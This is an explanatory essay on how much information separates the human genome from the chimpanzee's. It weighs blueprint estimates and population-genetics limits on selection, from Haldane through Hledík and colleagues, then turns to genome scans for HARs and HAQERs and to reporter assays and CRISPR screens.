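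In the other version, Smith counted the separate segments that make up each gene's RNA as molecules in their own right. There are then 414,800 kinds, which need 32.4 million bits, and 2% of that is 81 kilobytes. He thought either result could be wrong by a factor of four in each direction. (The network in step 2 should take 0.96 million bits, not the 0.66 million he printed. Correcting this slip in both versions gives about 7 and 93 kilobytes.)

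The first four steps are guesses about an average molecule. Two inputs per molecule looks low for a gene like the stickleback's *Pitx1*, which has separate switches for different tissues. Smith allowed that a more complicated network might triple the total. He also cited a calculation by Eric Baum, which came to 1.7 million bits after Smith corrected it. About one random protein in 100 billion can bind a certain molecule, so 37 bits might be enough to pick out a protein by its function. Multiplying 37 bits by the number of genes, and doubling to allow for regulation, gives the 1.7 million. The agreement with Smith's total is interesting, but Baum's figure extrapolates from one experiment on a single function to every protein in the body.

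The 2% in the last step is much harder to defend. Smith took it from the "98% similarity" of human and chimpanzee DNA, but we can't infer the share of reactions that differ from the share of letters that differ. Smith's footnote implies that 71% of genes code for proteins that differ between the two species. Using 71% instead of 2% changes his two results to 0.2 and 2.9 megabytes. But 71% is no better justified, since many changes to a protein barely affect how it works. The real share of reactions that differ is unknown, and the results are directly proportional to it.

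Smith argued that 2% errs on the high side, because many of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are not mental. This argument would work only if 2% were already high enough to cover all the differences in the network.

Smith also checked his result against the genomes. He took 40 million substitutions and indels, counted 2% of them as functional, and allowed ten bits for each, which makes 8 million bits. He halved this to count only changes in coding DNA, then halved it again to count only the human lineage, leaving 2 million bits, or 250 kilobytes. Using the functional share of 7–9% from Di and colleagues would roughly quadruple the 8 million bits. The 250 kilobytes is three times his larger estimate and about forty times his smaller one. Smith brought the result closer to his estimates by scaling it down again, because the proteome holds less information than the DNA. But this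 scaling works only if the same share of the proteome changed as of the DNA, which is the assumption he needed to check.

It's also unclear which animal the blueprint starts from. Smith described it as what builds a human-like intelligence "as opposed to some unintelligent animal", and he treated the non-mental parts of humans and other such mammals as identical. He used the chimpanzee only for the 2% difference. He suggested that readers who don't consider chimpanzees unintelligent substitute the genetic similarity between humans and whichever animal they prefer. For a mouse he quoted a similarity of 70–90%, which would multiply his results by 5 to 15, to between 30 kilobytes and 1.2 megabytes. His main results therefore describe the step from a chimpanzee to a human only if the chimpanzee counts as the unintelligent animal and the 2% holds.

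### What the figures leave out

The 40-megabyte bound for substitutions in both lineages comes from counting them, without any biological assumptions. The 22-megabyte figure for the human lineage also assumes that the changes divide about evenly between the two lineages. Any further reduction depends on a judgement that the omitted changes had no relevant effect. A filter for functional DNA can easily omit changes that did. For instance, if a mutation destroyed an enhancer in our ancestors, the sequence is no longer functional in humans, so the filter will miss it even if the loss altered the brain.

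Counting functional letters also doesn't measure how much information natural selection put into them. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows this with a model genome of 5 million letters in which the effect of each letter depends on all the others. Starting from a random sequence, evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations because any further single change would be harmful. Selection then protects every letter, so counting two bits per letter gives 10 million bits, even though almost the whole sequence is as random as it was at the start. Real genomes are less extreme, but some of the bits in any list of functional changes will also come from accidents of history that a different working brain could do without.

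All these figures also leave out the ape's genome itself, the living cell needed to read the edited genome, and the mother needed to carry the embryo. Peck and Waxman put the human genome at about 700 megabytes. By a simple count that they criticise, its functional part is at least 49 megabytes. That is about two thousand times the 24 kilobytes of changes in HARs, and nearly all of it was inherited from apes and earlier ancestors.

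Smith was struck that his blueprint is shorter than many computer programs that show no intelligence. But human evolution started with a working primate brain, which a programmer does not have, and Smith suggested that much of the machinery for intelligence was probably in place long before humans. He also noted that people learn from each other, and estimated that a few days to months of reading and listening supply more information than passes through his genetic bottleneck.

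| What the description covers | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome, given a chimpanzee's, with all unmatched letters spelled out | about 150 MB | Rough upper bound, certainly much too high |
| Substitutions in both lineages, at 1.23% | 40 MB | Upper bound |
| Substitutions in the human lineage | 22 MB | Upper bound if half the changes occurred there |
| Human-lineage substitutions in functional DNA, at a share of 7–9% | 1.5–2 MB | Estimate; 0.9–2.6 MB under other assumptions |
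| Strictly defined human substitutions in likely regulatory DNA, from Yan and colleagues | 0.7 MB | Upper bound for these changes only, given a map of that DNA |
| Changes in 3,171 HARs | 24 KB | Good estimate for these changes only |
| One duplication of 250,000 letters, before later mutations | 82 bits | Upper bound |
| Smith's blueprint for human intelligence | 6 or 81 KB | Guess that depends on the 2% share |

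## Population genetics: how much selection could have added since the split

Every filter in the last section depended on a judgement about which DNA matters. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread, can provide a bound without that judgement. If natural selection can add only a limited amount of information to a species in each generation, the number of generations since the split limits the total it has added.

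Six million years at 25 years per generation makes 240,000 generations, and the dates that Yoo and colleagues give for the split would make it 220,000 to 252,000. The rate at which selection adds information is much harder to estimate. Proposals range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, so the total could be anywhere from a few kilobytes to more than the whole list of substitutions contains.

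### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics, made an early estimate of how many deaths it takes for natural selection to replace one gene variant with another in "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957; reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990). Suppose a variant is rare because it is harmful, and then the environment changes and the variant becomes useful. It spreads because individuals without it die young or fail to breed more often than those with it.

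The simplest case is an organism with one copy of each gene. Let *q* be the frequency of the old variant and *k* its disadvantage. In each generation a share *kq* of the population dies for lack of the new variant, and *q* falls by about *kq*(1 − *q*). Adding up the deaths over all generations gives

D = −ln p₀,

where p₀ is the frequency at which the new variant started. The disadvantage *k* has dropped out, because weaker selection kills fewer individuals per generation but takes proportionally more generations. If the new variant starts at one in 10,000, D is 9.2, so the deaths add up to 9.2 times the size of the population. Organisms with two copies of each gene usually pay more, between 10 and 100 times the population, and Haldane took 30 as a representative value.

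Haldane then considered how often a species could complete a substitution and still survive. At one substitution every *n* generations, its capacity to reproduce falls to about e^(−30/*n*) of what it could be. At *n* = 7.5 only 2% is left, which he thought hardly compatible with survival. At *n* = 43 half is left, and he called this fairly intense selection. He thought *n* = 300 was more probable, which gives a loss of about 10%.

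At one substitution per 300 generations, selection could have made 800 substitutions since the split. Listing them at about 24 bits each would take only 2.4 kilobytes. But the 300 comes from Haldane's judgment of how strong selection usually is, and his derivation also allows one substitution per 43 generations, or 5,600 since the split. Haldane found that 300 agreed with the fossil record, but he also wrote that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

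In *Natural selection and gene substitution*, Kimura and Crow report that the mathematician William Feller objected to Haldane's calculation. Feller argued that the cost of selection may be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane neglected how selection changes the population.

Haldane's limit of 800 substitutions applies only to those driven by selection. Creationists have compared it with the millions of substitutions observed to argue that humans and apes cannot share an ancestor. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* answers that most of the differences probably spread by chance, which requires no selective deaths. Others spread because they were near a selected gene, and the total also includes changes in the chimpanzee lineage.

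### From deaths to bits

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961) defines the information in a genetic outcome as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. The paper shows that selection accumulates information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while better variants replace old ones.

Without selection, a variant at frequency p₀ has a chance p₀ of eventually taking over. If selection makes it certain to take over, the gain is log₂(1/p₀) bits. In Haldane's simplest case, this requires selective deaths equal to ln(1/p₀) times the population size, so deaths equal to the population size yield 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. Kimura's value for the loss of fitness, 0.199 per generation, then gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or 9 kilobytes since the split. Kimura estimated that higher animals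 have accumulated about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian.

In 1995 Robert Worden proposed a limit on how fast selection can add information, and he defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measured information in the phenotype, the body and behaviour that the genes help to produce. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. Halving the spread of body weights in a species also adds a bit.

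Worden's limit is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the average number of offspring per couple. If a couple has four offspring, on average only two can go on to breed, so selection removes half, which is one bit. With 16 offspring the limit is three bits. The limit covers all the traits of the species together, so Worden expected the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

Animals have had brains for over 500 million years, or an estimated 100 million generations. Worden reasoned that if brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation, the design of any animal brain contains at most about 10 million bits. The rapid growth of the human brain took only about two million years, which is 80,000 generations at 25 years each. (Worden writes 10,000, which would make a generation 200 years long.) He concluded that the design added to the human brain is at most a few per cent of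 the total, and that language must be built mainly on abilities that other primates already have.

At one bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, since the split. If the limit is sound, this strongly supports the argument from a small genetic difference, because the total doesn't depend on how many letters changed or which of them affect the brain.

One of Worden's arguments about language fails even if the limit is sound. The linguist Noam Chomsky and colleagues had proposed that human grammar depends on a single operation, called merge, which appeared in one rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposed that merge needs 24 bits of new design. In a population of about 8,000 (2¹³), the chance that someone has all 24 bits by luck is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹. He dismissed the proposal on the principle that we can reject any account that needs an event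 less likely than one in a billion. But 2⁻¹¹ is about one in 2,000, far above that threshold, and the chance increases over multiple generations.

### What sex changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay derived a very different rate. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

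A random genome has about *G*/2 good bits, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Keeping only the better half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*. If offspring are copies of one parent, the population soon becomes nearly identical, and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genomes and restores the variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average by nearly as much again.

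For a genome of 100 million bits, √*G* is 10,000. The rate of progress, 0.4√*G*, falls as good states become common, but without harmful mutations every bit would be in its good state after about 20,000 generations, or half a million years. In this model, the time since the split therefore sets no useful limit on how much information selection could have added.

Worden replied in 2022 that MacKay's assumption that the effects of separate letters add up is so unrealistic that the result applies to no living species. How a protein folds is not a sum over its amino acids. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum, because a single factor of zero makes a product zero. He thought the same must be true of the brain's wiring. He also objected that useful variants are much rarer than harmful ones and take many generations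 to find.

The objection about rarity is a good one, since MacKay's model starts with good variants in half the population at every site. The objection about products is weaker, because MacKay claimed only that the effects of many small changes near the current genome combine roughly linearly. If two changes each raise fitness by 1%, the combined gain is 2.01% when the effects are multiplied and 2% when they are added. Worden's examples involve parts that break altogether, and selection quickly removes such defects in any model.

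An example from Worden shows where the two models differ. A new sense organ needs 40 bits of design and evolves in ten stages of four bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. A variant that starts in one individual in 16 needs about 130 generations to reach half the population, so ten stages take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. Worden could think of no way for sex to speed this up. But the calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another, which is necessary only when a part is useless until another part is in place. If the ten variants are useful independently of one another, a sexual population can spread all of them at once, and the rate rises tenfold.

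In *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Tim Tyler adds that Worden left out selection among sperm and eggs, which can change the frequency of variants without any animal dying. Tyler also criticised MacKay's model for assuming that animals mate at random.

### The 25-megabyte bound and its withdrawal

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used Worden's limit for a different purpose in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He wanted to know how much meaningful information a genome can hold, since selection must keep repairing what mutation damages:

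1. Selection in mammals supplies about one bit per generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually costs one death. A very harmful one kills its first carrier, while a slightly harmful one spreads to many carriers before it kills one of them.
3. So every meaningful letter needs about the same amount of selection to maintain it.
4. Copying errors occur at about one letter in 100 million per generation, so one bit of selection can maintain about 100 million letters.
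5. At two bits per letter, the meaningful part of the human genome is at most 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote a short program to check this, but it did not give the expected result. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, rather than with the inverse, as step 4 had assumed.

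A later wiki page by Yudkowsky and others, *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution*, explains the mistake. One death can remove several mutations rather than just one, because the individuals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If an average individual carries *n* harmful mutations, the half of the population with more of them and the half with fewer differ by roughly √*n*, and removing the worse half removes about that many per genome. At an error rate of *u* per letter, selection can keep up with mutation in a genome of up to about 1/*u*² letters. If *u* is one in 100 million, the limit is 10¹⁶ letters, several million times the length of the human genome.

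Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte calculation and asked readers not to cite it. He still believed more broadly that evolution has some speed limit, and said that about one bit per generation seemed to fit the observed pace. The figure may fit that pace, but he based it on an impression rather than deriving it as a limit.

Chris Watkins derived the same inverse-square relation in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). He imagined a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. After many generations she releases the flies, and a colleague outside catches one and reads its genome. The length of the longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. This length is proportional to 1/*u*² with sexual reproduction, but is limited to about (log *N*)/*u* without it, where *N* is the population size. The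 1/*u*² result requires a population of at least 1/(4*u*), which for mammals is 25 million breeding animals, but Worden cites an estimate of about 10,000 for early *Homo sapiens*.

### A general bound

Worden and MacKay disagreed partly over definitions, since Worden counted traits and MacKay counted good letters. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a definition that covers both and proves a limit for finite populations, whether or not they reproduce sexually.

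Imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times over, once with selection and once without. Chance makes every run different, so each outcome *u* has a probability ψ(*u*) with selection and φ(*u*) without it. The information that selection has put in is the divergence between the two:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u)/φ(u)].

At a site with two possible letters that are equally likely without selection, D is one bit if selection makes one letter certain and 0.53 bits if selection makes it 90% likely. With four letters that are equally likely without selection, D is two bits if selection makes one certain. D is zero at any site that selection does not affect.

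This can be calculated for the frequencies of all genotypes in a population (X), for one genome drawn from it (G), or for a trait of the individual with that genome (Z). Hledík and colleagues proved that

D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z).

Selection can't specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genomes behind it, and it can't specify genomes more precisely than it specifies the population. A limit on D(X) therefore also limits the information in bodies and brains, which was Worden's concern.

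By this measure, MacKay's first round of selection produces a divergence of only about half a bit for the whole genome. It adds about 4,000 good letters to a genome of 100 million, which raises the chance of a good state at each site from 50% to 50.004%. The gain per generation then grows with this bias and reaches thousands of bits after a few thousand generations.

Next, the authors define the cost of selection, C. If a genotype has frequency *x* and relative fitness *w* (its expected number of offspring divided by the population's average), then

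C = Σ x w log₂ w.

When half the population breeds and the other half, because of its genes, does not, the breeders have *w* = 2 and C is one bit. This is the same as Worden's limit for a couple with four offspring. Earlier theories held that a population gains at most about C bits in a generation. The new limit is

gain per generation ≤ kN⟨C⟩,

where *N* is the population size, ⟨C⟩ is the average cost, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. For a sexual population of 10,000 this is 20,000 times the old limit.

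### Why weak selection is cheap

The factor *N* comes from the number of births. Each parent of each newborn is a draw from the population, and selection biases every draw by *C* bits. With *k* parents per newborn, *N* births give *kN* biased draws and a total of *kNC* bits. How many of these bits last depends on whether the draws affect different things.

Suppose a useful variant starts as one copy among 100 individuals, and only its carrier may breed, so it takes over in a single generation. By chance alone it would have had a 1% probability of taking over, so selection has supplied log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost C is also 6.6, so the population has gained one bit per unit of cost. The limit would have allowed a hundred times as much information, but all hundred draws produced the same variant, and most of the selection was wasted on making it spread quickly.

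If selection only doubles the variant's chance of taking over, from 1% to 2%, the formula gives 0.0056 bits, and the lowest possible total cost is a hundredth of that number. About 1,200 such variants would supply the same 6.6 bits at a total cost as low as 0.066. The actual cost of selection is somewhat higher than this minimum but approaches it as the advantage gets smaller. The gain per unit of cost therefore ranges from one bit under the strongest selection to *N* bits under very weak selection.

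Maintaining information follows a similar pattern. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites, each with a good and a bad variant, and shuffled the genomes freely every generation. Each good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. Selection kept the good variant at a frequency of about two-thirds, so a single site held only 0.088 bits. But a typical individual had about 670 good variants, roughly 11 standard deviations above the 500 expected by chance. Together, the 1,000 sites held 88 bits, at a selection cost of 0.0012 per generation.

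In this simulation, the effects on fitness multiply, as Worden said they should, and weak selection still maintains information at a low selective cost. The cost is higher when variants interfere with one another. With strong selection, or without recombination, the simulated populations maintained less information for the same selective cost.

### The ceiling since the split

To apply the limit to the human lineage we need a population size and a cost. Take 10,000 breeding individuals with selection on both parents, and suppose that inherited differences in relative fitness have a variance of 0.1. The cost can't be greater than the variance divided by ln 2:

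- C ≤ 0.1/0.693 = 0.144
- gain ≤ 2 × 10,000 × 0.144, or about 2,900 bits per generation
- over 240,000 generations, about 690 million bits, or 87 megabytes

When selection is weak, the cost is close to half of this maximum, which lowers the total to 43 megabytes. Even the lower figure is more than the 40 megabytes needed to list every substitution in both lineages, and about twice the 22 megabytes for the human lineage alone. (The 150 megabytes for the whole genome is larger, but only because it spells out sequence that could be copied.)

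A list also uses most of its bits to record positions, which are not part of the divergence. If selection had determined all 17.5 million human substitutions, at two bits each, it would have added 35 million bits. At the ceiling, that would take about 12,000 generations, or 300,000 years.

This is not an estimate of what happened. Hledík and colleagues calculate that modest differences in reproductive success would allow selection to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations, but they add that this is unlikely to have occurred. Some selection was strong and therefore required large differences in reproductive success. When conditions change, selection can undo earlier gains. Much of selection also goes towards removing harmful mutations, which a population must keep doing just to maintain what it has. Useful mutations also have to arise before selection can favour them.

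The variance of 0.1 is also an assumption. The ceiling is proportional to the variance, so a variance of 0.001 would lower it from 87 megabytes to 0.87 megabytes, and a variance of about 0.00003 would lower it to Worden's 30 kilobytes.

### How many substitutions were adaptive

Genome data can give some idea of how much selection did, as opposed to how much it could have done. The usual method, the McDonald–Kreitman test, compares genetic changes that alter an amino acid with silent ones. If both kinds spread only by chance, their ratio should be the same among the variants within a species as among the differences between species. Positive selection spreads useful variants through a species quickly, so they add to the differences between species but add little to the variation within one.

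Suppose there are 200 amino acid changes for every 300 silent ones between humans and chimpanzees, but only 180 amino acid changes for every 300 silent ones among the variants people carry. The 20 extra changes suggest that 10% of the amino acid differences between the species were adaptive.

Published results for humans disagree. Boyko, Williamson and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Evolutionary Impact of Amino Acid Mutations in the Human Genome*, concluded that positive selection could account for 10–20% of the amino acid differences between humans and chimpanzees. Zhang and Li (2005) put a very different result in their title, *Human SNPs Reveal No Evidence of Frequent Positive Selection*. (SNPs are single-letter variants within a species.)

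Slightly harmful variants are one reason for the uncertainty. They persist within a species but rarely spread to all of it, so the test undercounts adaptive changes. But if our ancestors were once fewer than present-day genetic variation suggests, slightly harmful changes could have spread by chance more often, and the test would wrongly count them as adaptive.

According to the Chimpanzee Consortium, a typical protein acquired one amino acid change in the human lineage. With about 20,000 genes, that makes roughly 20,000 changes. If 10–20% of these were adaptive, there were 2,000 to 4,000 adaptive substitutions, or one every 60 to 120 generations. That is already 2.5 to 5 times Haldane's figure of 800. This doesn't refute his method, because by his formula the species would keep 60–78% of its capacity to reproduce, and he thought it could survive with half.

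Adaptive changes in non-coding DNA could greatly raise the total. If 7–9% of the human-lineage substitutions fall in functional DNA, as Di and colleagues' share implies, there are 1.2 to 1.6 million of them, nearly all non-coding. Each 1% of these that was adaptive would add 12,000 to 16,000 to the total. Adding 12,000 to the protein changes would give 14,000 to 16,000, or one every 15 to 17 generations. By Haldane's formula, the species would then have only 14–17% of its reproductive capacity left. The adaptive percentage is very uncertain, because most mutations in an enhancer do nothing and a few adaptive ones are hard to detect among them.

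These counts can't show whether Worden's limit held in practice. On Kimura's measure, a variant that starts at a frequency of one in 10,000 and spreads to the whole species adds 13 bits, so 2,000 to 4,000 adaptive changes in proteins add between 3 and 7 kilobytes, well under the 30-kilobyte limit. But the test detects only variants that spread that far. Selection can also shift the frequencies of thousands of variants slightly without completing any substitutions. Traits such as brain size, which Carroll expects to be highly polygenic, are the most likely to have evolved this way.

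### Which limits bind

| Limit | What it assumes | Most that selection could add in 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane | A cost of 30 per substitution and a 10% loss of reproductive capacity | 800 substitutions |
| Kimura | A loss of fitness of 0.199 per generation | 9 KB |
| Worden | One bit per generation, shared by all traits | 30 KB |
| Hledík and colleagues, strongest selection | Fitness variance of 0.1, one bit per unit of cost | 4 KB |
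| Hledík and colleagues, weak selection on many sites | Fitness variance of 0.1, population of 10,000 | 43 MB |

The last two rows have the same population and the same variance in fitness. They differ only in whether selection acts strongly on one variant at a time or weakly on very many at once, which changes the estimate by a factor of about ten thousand.

Selection can add only about a bit per generation when each improvement has to wait for the previous one, when selection is strong enough to fix a variant almost at once, or when a population reproduces without sex. Parts of human evolution may have met the first condition, but nobody has shown that human evolution as a whole did, and human ancestors reproduced sexually. So 30 kilobytes is a reasonable guess at what selection added, but it could have added more.

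The limit that Hledík and colleagues proved is valid, but it is too high to help the argument. Listing every human-lineage substitution in functional DNA would take 1.5 to 2 megabytes. If selection drove all of these substitutions and we count every bit of the list, selection would have had to supply 50 to 67 bits per generation. That rate is far above Worden's limit, but Hledík and colleagues' limit allows it in a population of 10,000 with a fitness variance of only about 0.002.

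## Genome scans and mass screens: which changes were selected and which do anything

Population genetics gives limits on the number of selected changes that range from hundreds to many millions, but these limits don't identify particular changes. To find candidates, biologists use genome scans, which compare DNA by computer to find stretches that changed in an unusual way in the human lineage. They then test the candidates, often thousands at a time, in living cells.

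### How to find a human accelerated region

A scan for human accelerated regions (HARs) has four steps:

1. Align the human genome with those of many other species.
2. Keep the stretches that hardly differ among the other species.
3. Estimate how many changes each stretch should have acquired in the human lineage, given how slowly it changed elsewhere.
4. Keep the stretches where the human lineage has significantly more changes than that.

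DNA this stable probably has a function, and a burst of human changes could mean that the function changed. A stretch that lost its function would also change faster, because selection would stop protecting it, but only as fast as unprotected DNA. Unprotected DNA has about 0.6 changes per hundred letters in the human lineage, while HARs average 1.7.

Katherine Pollard and colleagues published a list of 49 such regions in 2006, of which HAR1 was the most extreme. According to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*, the expected number of changes in HAR1 since the split from chimpanzees is 0.27, but it has 18, and each replaced an A or a T with a C or a G. Chimpanzees and chickens differ there at only two positions, although their lineages separated some 300 million years ago. If changes fell at random at the expected rate, the chance of 18 or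 more would be about one in 10²⁶. Researchers found all 18 changes in each of the 24 people they checked.

The effects of the changes are much less clear. Certain early neurons in the fetal cortex copy HAR1 into RNA, but *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) notes that this pattern of activity has hardly changed since the ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys separated. As of 2015, nobody had found a clear effect of mutations in HAR1.

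Few HARs stand out as HAR1 does. A typical HAR has four or five changes in humans and about 0.5 in chimpanzees. If 0.5 is the expected number, about one stretch in 5,800 will have five or more changes by chance. A scan of 100,000 stretches would therefore find about 17 by chance, and each team has to decide how many false positives it will accept.

The lists therefore differ considerably. *Evolution of DNA methylation in the human brain* gives the sizes of four early sets as 721, 1,356, 992 and 63 regions. These add up to 3,132, and Capra and colleagues merged them into 2,649, so the teams had mostly found different regions. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, a 2026 review by Song, Greenberg and colleagues, puts the combined catalogue at 3,171. One newer scan compared humans with 240 other mammals and found 312 HARs. Another used many newly sequenced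 primates and found 1,674. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different definitions of conservation and acceleration, including the choice of species. A stretch of DNA that is stable among primates but variable among other mammals can qualify in a primate scan and be missed in a mammal-wide one.

Even the longest list of human accelerated regions (HARs) covers little of the genome. Based on the average length and number of changes per region, its 3,171 HARs contain about 840,000 letters and 14,000 of the roughly 17.5 million substitutions in the human lineage. HARs lie near genes for neural development more often than expected by chance. But variants that affect the skeletal proportions needed for walking upright also tend to lie near HARs, so the list is not specific to the brain.

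### Lost DNA, and fast change outside conserved DNA

The same alignments also show conserved DNA that humans have lost. According to Song and colleagues, the first study looked for deletions longer than 25 letters and found 583. A later one found 10,032 deletions shorter than 31 letters. Each deletion takes few bits to describe because only its location and length are needed. At about 25 bits each, all 10,032 would fit in 31 kilobytes.

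Some of these small deletions have effects in cells. Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The functional and evolutionary impacts of human-specific deletions in conserved elements*, describe one that removes a single letter from an active enhancer in *HDAC5*, a gene involved in producing neurons. They also restored the chimpanzee sequence at another deletion, near the gene *LOXL2*, in human cells, which altered the activity of *LOXL2* and of genes involved in synapses and in myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres.

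Both kinds of scan start from conserved DNA, but about 95% of the human genome is not conserved, and new functions may have arisen there. In *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions*, Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025) searched for human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs. They aligned 20 complete sets of chromosomes from humans and other apes, then reconstructed the sequences of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees and the common ancestor of the human samples. They moved a 500-letter window along the genome and kept the places where at least 29 letters had changed between the two ancestors, compared with about three in an average window.

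This gave 1,596 regions, which cover 0.05% of the genome. An earlier scan used one genome per species and found 1,581, but a third of those did not reappear when the team repeated the scan with complete genomes. In many of the missing regions, variation among living people had looked like a difference between species. The new list may also shrink, because none of the human samples has African ancestry.

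By the same threshold, the chimpanzee lineage has 2,517 fast-changing regions and the bonobo lineage 2,403. Both are well above the human total.

### Fast mutation and biased repair

A region can change quickly without selection if mutations arise more often there. Luo and colleagues found that they do in HAQERs, though not in HARs. To see whether selection also played a part, they compared the changes with variation among living people, much as the McDonald–Kreitman test does. A smaller share of the changed positions still varies from person to person in HAQERs than in random regions, even when the researchers left out repetitive DNA, where variants are harder to detect. This suggests positive selection on HAQERs as a set, though the researchers expect that some individual HAQERs evolved neutrally.

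A second process, GC-biased gene conversion, is harder to rule out. When the body makes eggs and sperm, the chromosomes from the two parents pair up and exchange pieces. Where the paired strands have different letters, repair enzymes keep a G or C more often than an A or T. Someone who inherited an A from one parent and a G from the other will pass on the G slightly more than half the time. The G can spread through the whole species even if it is useless. Its spread also reduces variation among people, so a useless change can pass the test Luo and colleagues used.

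All 18 changes in HAR1 went in the direction that this repair favours. If each change had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all 18 would is about 1 in 262,000. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* raises the same objection to HAR2, whose changes fit biased repair better than adaptation.

Abeykoon, Dzikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, reply that repair and selection can work together. They studied 107 HAQERs that had gained unusually many CG pairs (a C followed by a G). A dense cluster of these pairs tends to keep DNA open to the proteins that regulate genes, so selection could have favoured it. Biased repair alone should create CG pairs about as often as GC pairs. The 107 HAQERs gained 1.46 CG pairs for every GC pair, compared with 1.08 in regions elsewhere in the genome that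 show signs of biased repair.

This is evidence of selection for CG pairs in particular, but the researchers chose the 107 regions for having gained so many CG pairs, and that choice alone would raise the ratio. They acknowledge this possible bias. Their broader point, that signs of biased repair don't rule out selection, is reasonable.

Whether selection drove a change is also separate from whether the change does anything. The human version of HAR2 can activate a gene in a part of the developing limb where the chimpanzee version does not do so reliably. If biased repair produced this change, it is still a functional difference, but selection did not supply the information.

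### Reporter assays

A reporter assay tests whether a stretch of DNA can act as an enhancer. Researchers join the stretch to a gene whose product is easy to detect, put both into cells and measure how active the gene becomes. In an early test of HARs, Capra and colleagues used mouse embryos and a gene that turns tissue blue. Of 17 HARs that were consistently active, five showed suggestive differences between the human and chimpanzee versions. Two of the human versions were active in a larger part of the developing brain than the chimpanzee versions, and another was active in a smaller part of the limb.

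To test thousands of stretches of DNA at once, researchers give each one a barcode, a short, unique DNA tag. The cells copy the barcode into RNA along with the reporter gene. Researchers calculate each stretch's activity by dividing the number of RNA copies of its barcode by the number of DNA copies that entered the cells.

Whalen and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment*, combined such assays with a program that predicts the effect of each change. They tested 714 HARs in neural progenitors, the dividing cells in the developing brain that give rise to neurons. For 159 of the HARs, the human and chimpanzee versions differed in activity. Each version was almost equally active in human and chimpanzee cells, so the differences came from the HARs' own sequences, not from the cells around them. Pizzollo, Zintel and Babbitt (2022),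 in *Differentially Active and Conserved Neural Enhancers Define Two Forms of Adaptive Noncoding Evolution*, also used cells from both species and extended the test from progenitors to neurons.

Far more HARs act as enhancers than differ in enhancer activity between humans and chimpanzees. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) cites evidence that almost half of all HARs are enhancers. But Song and colleagues report that across several large assays, only about 3–30% of the tested variants affected enhancer activity. Those variants also included changes that separate living people from Neanderthals and Denisovans.

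A reporter assay removes the DNA from its normal place, so it can't identify the gene that the enhancer normally controls. Maps of how DNA folds inside the cell can help, because an enhancer often touches its target gene. *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions during human and chimpanzee neurodevelopment* uses such maps to link 1,590 HARs to 2,963 genes that they contact in the neural stem cells of both species. These shared targets often differ in activity between human and chimpanzee cells, while targets found in only one of the species show no such tendency. HARs thus seem to have adjusted connections that the common ancestor already had, which fits the view that the human changes were edits to a working ape brain. It is still unknown how many such edits a human brain needs.

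### Disrupting DNA in its normal place

CRISPR tools use a short piece of RNA, called a guide, to lead a protein to a matching place in the genome. The protein Cas9 cuts the DNA there, and the cell often damages the sequence while repairing it. In CRISPR interference, a modified protein silences the DNA there without cutting it. For a mass screen, researchers give a large population of cells a mixture of guides, let the cells grow, and then count the guides. If a guide has become rarer, the cells that carried it grew more slowly.

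Geller, Noble and colleagues (2024), in *Massively parallel disruption of enhancers active in human neural stem cells*, used Cas9 to disrupt 10,674 genes and 26,385 conserved pieces of 2,227 enhancers. Disrupting an enhancer generally affected growth less than disrupting a gene, though a few enhancers had severe effects. Song and colleagues report that the screen included 409 HARs and that disrupting 15 of them affected growth.

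Those 15 HARs help control how neural stem cells multiply, which could influence brain size. But the screen damaged the human sequences and did not compare them with the chimpanzee ones. If a HAR is essential to growth in both species, its human changes may have made no difference.

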